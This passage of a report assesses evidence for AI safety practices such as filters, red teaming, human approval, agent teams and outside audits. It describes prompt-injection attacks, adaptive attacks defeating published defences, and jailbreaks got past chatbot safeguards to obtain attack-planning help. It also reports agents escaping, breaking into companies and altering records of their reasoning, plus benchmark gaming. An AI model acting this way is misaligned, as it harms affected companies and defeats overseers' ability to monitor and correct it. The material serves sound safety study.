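| Individual neurons are mostly readable | Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases | Whether reading neurons prevents harm that other methods would miss |

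## Evidence on filters, red teaming and human approval

Filters and human approval work outside the model, so a developer can remove either one without changing the model. That makes them easier to test than safety training. Researchers have found that some filters have large effects, but in the largest test of human approval, people stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

### How developers layer and score filters

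Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, runs commands on a user's computer, some of which could delete files or leak passwords. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a set of automatic checks that can replace the user's approval:

1. An input check scans the web pages and files that the agent reads for planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the text reaches the agent.
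2. Simple rules let through actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file.
3. A fast output check gives a yes-or-no verdict on every other action, leaning towards blocking.
4. A slower check reasons about the actions that the fast one flagged and makes the final decision.

The output checks receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot sway them.

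Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their misses are independent, and 10% do when they miss the same attacks.

Developers usually report two error rates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a filter lets through, and the block rate is the share it stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks by mistake. Anthropic's slower check reduced false alarms but increased misses:

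| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because most actions are harmless. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the two checks would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. This may be tolerable, since a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the job.

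The 17% miss rate represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions all came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the filter might miss those more often.

### Tests with and without a filter

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, against agents with and without an automatic check:

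| Agent | Successful attacks without the check | Successful attacks with the check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models, in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |

Anthropic published these figures to promote its own product, but they are stronger evidence for OpenAI's check than for Anthropic's. OpenAI's check cut successful attacks from about 137 in 720 to 42, although the two Codex settings may also differ in other ways. Nearly every attack on the Claude models failed even without Anthropic's check, so there was almost nothing left for it to prevent.

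Another comparison found a larger effect. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tracks where the data in each file came from and blocks actions that would break the user's restrictions. The block reduced one agent's rate of forbidden actions from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The researchers designed both the monitor and the test, so an independent test might find a smaller benefit.

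Neither comparison shows how well a filter works against an attacker who studies it. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older Claude model, not against the checks.

### When attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most failed, though the original papers had reported near-zero failure rates for most of the twelve.

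This is the closest parallel in AI to a medical reversal, because a harder test contradicted favourable results that others might have relied on. But a medical reversal concerns a practice already in use, and a published defence may never have been adopted. The re-test also refuted a claim of near-perfect protection without showing that there was no benefit. A defence that experts can defeat may still stop a casual user who gives up after two attempts.

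The correction was fast by medical standards. Chatbot defences are a young field, so the original claims can have stood for only a few years, whereas doctors had used half of the overturned cancer practices for at least nine years. This somewhat supports the view that AI failures get noticed. Researchers can see immediately when an attack succeeds, and a handful of successes can disprove a claim of near-zero failure, so they did not need the equivalent of a medical trial that follows thousands of patients.

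However, the original tests had missed these failures, and ordinary use had not shown whether the defences worked. Skilled people had to try deliberately to break the defences to find the failures. Finding out whether a filter prevents crimes is unlikely to be as quick, because no attacker can test that in a few hours.

#### Measuring the effort to get through

If a determined expert can eventually beat any filter, the time this takes may be more informative than the share of attacks blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's filters on the hours needed to find a serious flaw, the number of serious flaws found per thousand attempts, and the share of ordinary requests refused in the first week of use. The version built for production was the most robust and had an acceptable refusal rate. This comparison helps in choosing a filter, but it does not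 show how much protection any of them adds.

The UK's AI Security Institute, working from outside the AI companies, measures how much effort it takes to bypass their models' safeguards. Its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts took 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection still varies between companies.

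A fortyfold increase is encouraging, but its value depends on the starting point. An increase from ten minutes would still be less than a working day, while an increase from a week would be most of a working year. The comparison also involves two different models, so it does not isolate the effect of a filter.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar trend for prompt injection. The success rates that developers reported fell for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high. These figures count an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts, which makes a large difference. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

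1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

They call filtering "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that it needs extra computing power and remains vulnerable to some attacks. They also say that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Whether red teaming reduces harm

Finding flaws reduces harm only if the developer repairs them and the repairs work against attacks that the red team did not try.

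Anthropic tested whether repairing an automatic check to catch attacks it had missed would also help it catch new ones. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and gave Anthropic a set that the check had missed. Anthropic repaired the check, mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the repaired check on other attacks that Anthropic had never received.

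The repaired check caught about half of the new attacks that it would previously have missed. It also missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Starting from a miss rate of 12%, the effect on 1,000 attacks would be roughly:

120 missed − 60 newly caught + 18 newly missed = 78 missed

Across all of Apollo's attacks, old and new, Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

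This is good evidence that red teaming can improve a filter beyond the particular flaws found. Holding back some of the attacks matters because otherwise Anthropic could have blocked the examples it was given and learned nothing about other attacks. The attacks were artificial, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

Apollo's test also did not measure harm after release, which matters most to the public. To measure it, a developer would need to compare similar products with and without the repairs and count leaked passwords, deleted files or other damage among their users. A fall in successful test attacks would be a poor surrogate for that comparison if real attackers used different methods, or if most of the damage came from mistakes the agent made without being attacked.

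### How well people catch dangerous actions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission. That figure alone does not show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they think harder about some requests than others.

To find out how many dangerous requests people approve, somebody has to plant them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a programming study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the wording of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check. Its published totals give the full breakdown:

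| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

People stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and the automatic filter stopped 937 (89%). Together they would have stopped 943, so adding human approval to the filter would have prevented only six more, or about half a percentage point.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they might have been less careful than usual. The 89% is meaningful only alongside a false-alarm rate, because a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is very large, and these objections may not fully explain it.

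The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who click fastest.

Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own setting, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Also, if the systems flagged more trivial problems in one group, serious harm would make up a smaller share of that group's flagged sessions even if it were equally common in both groups.

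#### When the request looks harmless

Some dangerous actions are hard to recognise from the agent's request for permission. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

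They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
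| The same information, organised around the likely consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the margin of error runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

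People in this study did much better than Anthropic's testers, even with the simplest screen. One likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe, which would keep anyone alert. It is harder to catch one dangerous request among hundreds of routine ones.

#### Rules that users write themselves

If constant requests wear people out, users could decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

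| How the assistant got permission | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 39.6% |

The model in the second group referred all seven excess actions to the user, as it should have, but users approved 46% of them.

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excess actions. They still felt as much in control as people in the other groups.

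Excess actions are not always harmful. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group alone, so not everyone was randomly assigned. The study is therefore better evidence that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well protected people are than of the exact downside of using rules.

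#### Confident and wrong

Approving finished work raises a similar problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic programming skills as they worked with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Participants readily spotted faults that made the checks fail, but other faults passed them.

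Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Average confidence was almost as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed it, so a manager could not have found the bad reviews by asking the reviewers how confident they were.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents did not help. Participants who had just seen a visible failure fixed half of the silent faults in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The sample is small, but it suggests that seeing a failure makes people more careful only briefly.

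Professionals may take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Sharma et al., 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Many users skip review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Nobody can tell from such reports how often approval prevented damage, because people rarely report accidents that were avoided.

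In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people used manipulative websites both alone and while supervising an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort. Because the comparison is with people working alone, it doesn't measure how much human approval adds to an agent.

### When agents check each other

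A developer could replace the tired human reviewer with more agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to organise them. It compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, a manager and eight programmers. The single agent and the team each had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

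The instructions asked for software that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The researchers could therefore compare how much safety teams and single agents gave up to save money. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Claude Mythos Preview than for the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Tests of a single agent were a poor guide to how a team would behave, and so were tests of a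 team on a different task.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Averaged over the five models, the sepsis results were:

| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15.2 |
| One agent becomes safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 |
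| *A single agent instead of a team* | *24.1* |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file, closed the gap for three of the models but gave uneven results for the other two. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable option.

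Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or left it to others. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of the gap in the news task. Another model identified the behaviours from the agents' records. The researchers had told it how each run ended, so it was not blinded, but it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

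The comparison is otherwise good, with around 30 runs for each combination of model and team. But software that treated every patient would score 100% on the safety measure, at enormous cost. The researchers used a single agent's choice as their standard for a sensible balance, and they tested only Claude models.

### Recommended more often than tested

Controlled tests like these are uncommon, at least in AI-assisted programming. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed academic papers, company reports, blogs and other sources on programming by describing to a model what the code should do. They counted 272 mentions of safeguards, such as automatic tests and human review:

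| How the source treated the safeguard | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Recommended it | 149 |
| Described it in use | 85 |
| Evaluated it | 38 |

Of the 38 evaluations, 16 found a benefit, eight had mixed results and four found that the safeguard failed or left the problem in place. The other ten gave no separate result for the safeguard. Several of the favourable evaluations assessed a whole tool, so the benefit may not have come from the safeguard. All four failures involved automatic testing. In one, code passed its functional tests but still had security flaws.

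None of the 15 evaluations of human review found that it failed, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. This may be because reading code closely works better than approving a stream of commands. But six of the 15 gave no separate result for human review, and people who build a tool have little reason to publish a finding that its review step is useless.

Experts sometimes judge whether a safeguard would work without testing it. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 AI incidents and decided which safeguard could have prevented or limited each one. This is a reasonable way to choose what to test, but nobody reran the incidents with the safeguards in place. The researchers also recommend that software reject an agent's work unless there is hard evidence that it is complete, such as a passed test. They found that only two of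 12 agent systems documented such a rule. The rule would stop an agent from claiming to have finished work it never did, but it would not have caught the silent faults in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, because that code had passed its checks.

### Claims and controlled evidence

| Claim | Best controlled evidence | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Filters stop most attacks on agents | Successful attacks on OpenAI's agent fell from 19.03% to 5.83% in the test that Anthropic commissioned | Attackers who adapt to the filter, and harm to users |
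| Published defences almost never fail | Most of twelve failed in the October 2025 re-test | Whether they stop less determined attackers |
| Red teaming makes a filter stronger | After repairs, a filter caught about half of the new attacks it would have missed, according to Anthropic | Whether users suffer less harm after release |
| People stop dangerous actions when an agent asks permission | Testers stopped 13.6% of planted commands in the experiment by Anthropic | How people behave when their own files are at risk |
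| Better approval screens help people | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2% in the study by Hossain and colleagues | Whether this lasts when unsafe requests are rare |
| Users are safer if they set rules in advance | They blocked fewer excess actions in the study by Yan | Rules that people use and adjust for months |
| Agents can keep each other safe | Mutual review did not reliably help, but a safety lead with a safety document did, as Srinivasan and colleagues found | Models from other companies, and real patients or readers |

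## Who could discover that a practice fails

A company can discover that a common safety practice barely works and publish the result, as Anthropic did with human approval. But that result also suited Anthropic, which was about to make an automatic check the default. Companies have less reason to look for results that would delay a release or discredit a safeguard they cannot replace. In medicine, outsiders paid for most of the trials that produced unwelcome results, and seven features of the system delayed them.

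### Medicine's causes of delay, in AI companies

AI developers rely on surrogate outcomes at least as heavily as cardiologists did. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. OpenAI has begun to compare some test results with behaviour in real use, which should help, but most published safety research still reports only test scores.

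Doctors were sometimes so sure a treatment worked that withholding it from a control group seemed cruel. AI developers seldom face that objection, because they can usually remove a safeguard from a model in a laboratory without harming anyone. But even a laboratory comparison can be dangerous if the model can reach outside systems. In the July break-ins, models running without some of their usual safeguards attacked real companies.

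Small samples are much less of a problem for AI companies than for doctors. A cardiologist might have had 30 patients to learn from, while Anthropic searched about 481 million records for cases in which its models broke into real systems. But a company sees only what happens on its own systems. If someone gets advice from a chatbot and commits a crime a month later, the company has a record of the advice but not of the crime.

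Unpublished results are harder to assess. Researchers could tell that journals presented antidepressants too favourably because the FDA had its own record of the trials. No regulator seems to keep a similar record of AI safety experiments, so outsiders cannot count the results a company leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish embarrassing accounts of the July break-ins, although Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

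Companies also have little legal duty to prove that a safeguard works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws that refer to safety frameworks. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. Because California penalizes companies for breaking their own promises, a company could obey the law while using safeguards that do nothing, especially if its promises are too vague to break easily.

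It is too early to say whether AI companies keep using practices after a bad result, as doctors did with stents. Anthropic did make its automatic check the default. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time in three months, after its agents escaped again. The second pause could mean that the company responds quickly or that its first response failed. Few AI practices have yet failed a test as clear as CAST, so companies have rarely had to decide whether to drop one.

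That leaves the problem of interested judges, for which the evidence is strongest.

### Companies that write their own rules

A company writes its own safety framework, decides whether a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds, and can change those thresholds later. If the framework doesn't reduce harm, the people who wrote it are best placed to notice.

In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

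| Area | Median score | Score for adopting every company's best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The standard was deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company could have scored three times the median just by copying commitments other AI companies had already made, so the difficulty of the subject cannot fully explain the low scores.

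Some of the gaps would make failures harder to notice. Almost no company described a way to find kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, in which someone outside the safety team checks its work. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

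The grades involve judgement. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since other graders also count research and test reports. SaferAI had itself helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it.

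More fundamentally, the grades do not measure how well a framework works, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. The researchers suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, assuming that higher-quality frameworks are associated with lower risk. Nobody seems to have tested that assumption, which is similar to the one doctors made about heart rhythm and survival.

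Companies may also fail to follow their own frameworks. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a public description of a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Grok 4's results on hacking tests also exceeded specific capability thresholds that xAI had included in a draft of its framework but left out of the final version.

#### Promises that became weaker

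WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that leading companies had backed away from earlier promises. The study was the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

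Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives some reasons for caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several members of the panel share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a model), because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. These points cast more doubt on the grades than on the weakened pledges, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published pledge.

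A company may have a good reason to revise a threshold, such as new evidence that the old one was in the wrong place. Clinical investigators face a similar problem, so they name their main outcome before a trial starts, which lets readers see if they switch to a more flattering one. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI companies often change their frameworks without recording what changed and why, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

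### Safeguards that were not running

A company can also have a safeguard without using it. At a briefing on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that switching off cybersecurity safeguards and doing too little red teaming might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though Gioino notes that he did not name a specific incident.

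Chan and his colleague Sam Manning had just published a paper with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, so he is not a hostile outsider. Both companies had already acknowledged the gap in their own cases. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring and filters on its public products when they broke into three companies.

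A developer that wants to know the most damage a model could do has to stop it from refusing, which is a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards. This reason applies less obviously to monitoring, which can record what a model does without interfering.

Partial use also makes it hard to judge a practice. In a trial of AI tools that draft medical notes, doctors used them in only about a third of visits, according to Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. The average saving across all visits therefore understated what the tools could save when doctors used them. A safety test could err in the other direction. Suppose that a monitor stops half of all dangerous actions where it is running, but covers only a third of the company's systems. If danger is spread evenly across them, the real reduction is:

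50% × 1/3 ≈ 17%

An evaluator who tested only a system with the monitor would report 50%.

Finding out afterwards what happened can be difficult too. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable".

### What people think they notice

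Staff who use a practice every day might seem likely to notice if it doesn't work. An experiment with AI programming tools in 2025 suggests otherwise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. Chance decided whether they could use AI for each task. Lobentanzer gives the results:

| | Time taken with AI |
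|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers did not realise that AI had slowed them down, even though they had done the work themselves. Outside experts were further off. Economists had predicted that the tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

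The slowdown result is now out of date, because the tools were from early 2025. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers were probably faster with AI by then. It could not measure the effect reliably, partly because many programmers did not want to do some of their tasks without AI. The trials of high-dose chemotherapy had struggled to recruit for much the same reason.

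The finding about perception has held up better, and it has some support from medicine. In a study of 252 doctors with AI note-taking software, 86.5% thought it had reduced the time they spent on notes, but their impressions were unrelated overall to the time they saved. People don't always overestimate AI, however. In another trial, programmers given the same self-contained task finished 56% faster with an AI tool but guessed that it had made them only about 35% faster.

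None of these trials, including METR's, tested a safety practice. But impressions of safety are likely to be even less reliable than impressions of speed, because programmers experience the hours a task takes, while people who maintain a filter don't experience the crimes it prevents or fails to prevent.

### Letting outsiders check

An independent test can show that a widely used tool works much less well than its developer reported. American hospitals widely adopted a model from the software company Epic that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Lobentanzer reports that researchers who checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays found a score of 0.63. At one alert threshold suitable for hospital use, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Some of the difference may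 come from testing the model on different patients, but they were the kind of patients it was meant to protect.

#### Evaluators with inside access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may disclose any such removal and say whether it was justified. The post also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

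These terms are a clear improvement on those of an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models, under which the company could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticise its reasoning but not look for evidence it had left out.

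METR published the first results of the closer access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator could therefore work inside a company and still publicly question its judgement.

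A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence that METR says often had several plausible readings.

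Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued six weeks earlier that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra also thinks the current enthusiasm for auditing is premature. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and nobody has good shared evidence about how well their efforts work, so evaluators should help produce that evidence first. An evaluator has an obvious interest in more work for evaluators, but the argument is sound, because an auditor cannot confirm the size of an effect that nobody has measured.

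Transluce's assessment at OpenAI may produce some of that evidence, since it is meant to find out how well the company's own tests capture deception and manipulation, not just whether staff carried out the tests.

#### Outside auditors and an industry body

Anthropic also says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's summary of the pledge does not specify who will pay them, what they will check or whether they may publish their findings.

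An audit of internal controls normally checks whether people follow a procedure. This is useful because it could reveal safeguards that are not running. But even if the procedure has no effect, an honest auditor could still find that everyone followed it.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who suggested a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority gets most of its funding from fees paid by the American brokerage firms it supervises. An AI version could pool the companies' money so that no evaluator depended on a single client, though the body would still depend on the industry for funding.

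#### A test the companies did not know about

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public matters for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. Its investigators used undercover accounts and did not ask the chatbots' developers for access. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four provided information that could be used for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to assess whether the information was viable.

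*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes more of the design. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about mass casualties and two to one about the electricity grid. It decided in advance to stop a test after 24 working hours if the chatbot had produced nothing usable. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources. All of these prompts failed, and the investigators succeeded only when they improvised. All four chatbots would have received a perfect score on a benchmark made of those prompts.

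OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, so about 99% were acceptable by that measure. GAO judged the whole conversation by whether the investigator got a workable plan from it, a measure much closer to the outcome that matters.

GAO's tests are good evidence that a determined person without special access could get past these products' safeguards, but weak evidence about how much the safeguards achieve. The safeguards responded in every case and might have stopped someone less persistent. GAO says that the information was not new and that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months, but it had no control group that planned attacks without AI or with an unprotected model. GAO also ran only four tests, on models that the companies have since updated.

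The arrangements differ in who controls the result and in what they can measure:

| Check | Who pays | Who may publish | Efficacy or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR is a nonprofit that raises donations; Anthropic provides the access | METR, after limited removals by Anthropic | Mainly the level of risk and the company's reasoning about it |
| Auditors under the accord | Presumably the companies that hire them | Unclear | Probably compliance |
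| GAO's covert tests | The public | GAO | Part of efficacy: whether safeguards can be bypassed |

### Money and permission

Nearly two thirds of the trials behind medical reversals had no industry funding. AI also has some independent funders. The UK government, for example, pays for the AI Security Institute, whose testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. Neither the institute nor GAO has to sell a model or keep a client.

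But independent funding is less useful in AI than in medicine. Investigators who doubt a drug can give it to half of their patients and a placebo to the other half, and they do not need the manufacturer's permission to withhold the drug. GAO could buy a subscription to a chatbot, but for the leading closed models, only the developer can provide a version without the safeguards to use as a control.

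Models with public weights are an exception, which gives some support to Mistral's defence of openness. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from 13 open models without needing anyone's permission. Outsiders can study safety training on such models in ways they can't with ChatGPT or Claude, although the results may not apply to larger models or to filters used only in a company's own product.

Developers can also provide the missing half of the comparison, which is access to models without their safeguards. Volunteers in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues used leading companies' models with the safety classifiers switched off. A company could give METR or a public institute similar access to measure what those classifiers prevent, and an evaluator working in the company's office is well placed to request it.

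## Trials that could test AI safety practices

An evaluator who can use a model without its safeguards has a possible control group. The evaluator still has to decide what to assign by chance, what the controls get instead, and which outcome to count. Six designs would cover most AI safety practices:

| Design | What chance assigns | Control | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies | Training runs from one starting model | Runs without the practice | Misbehaviour in tests | Few runs, because each is expensive |
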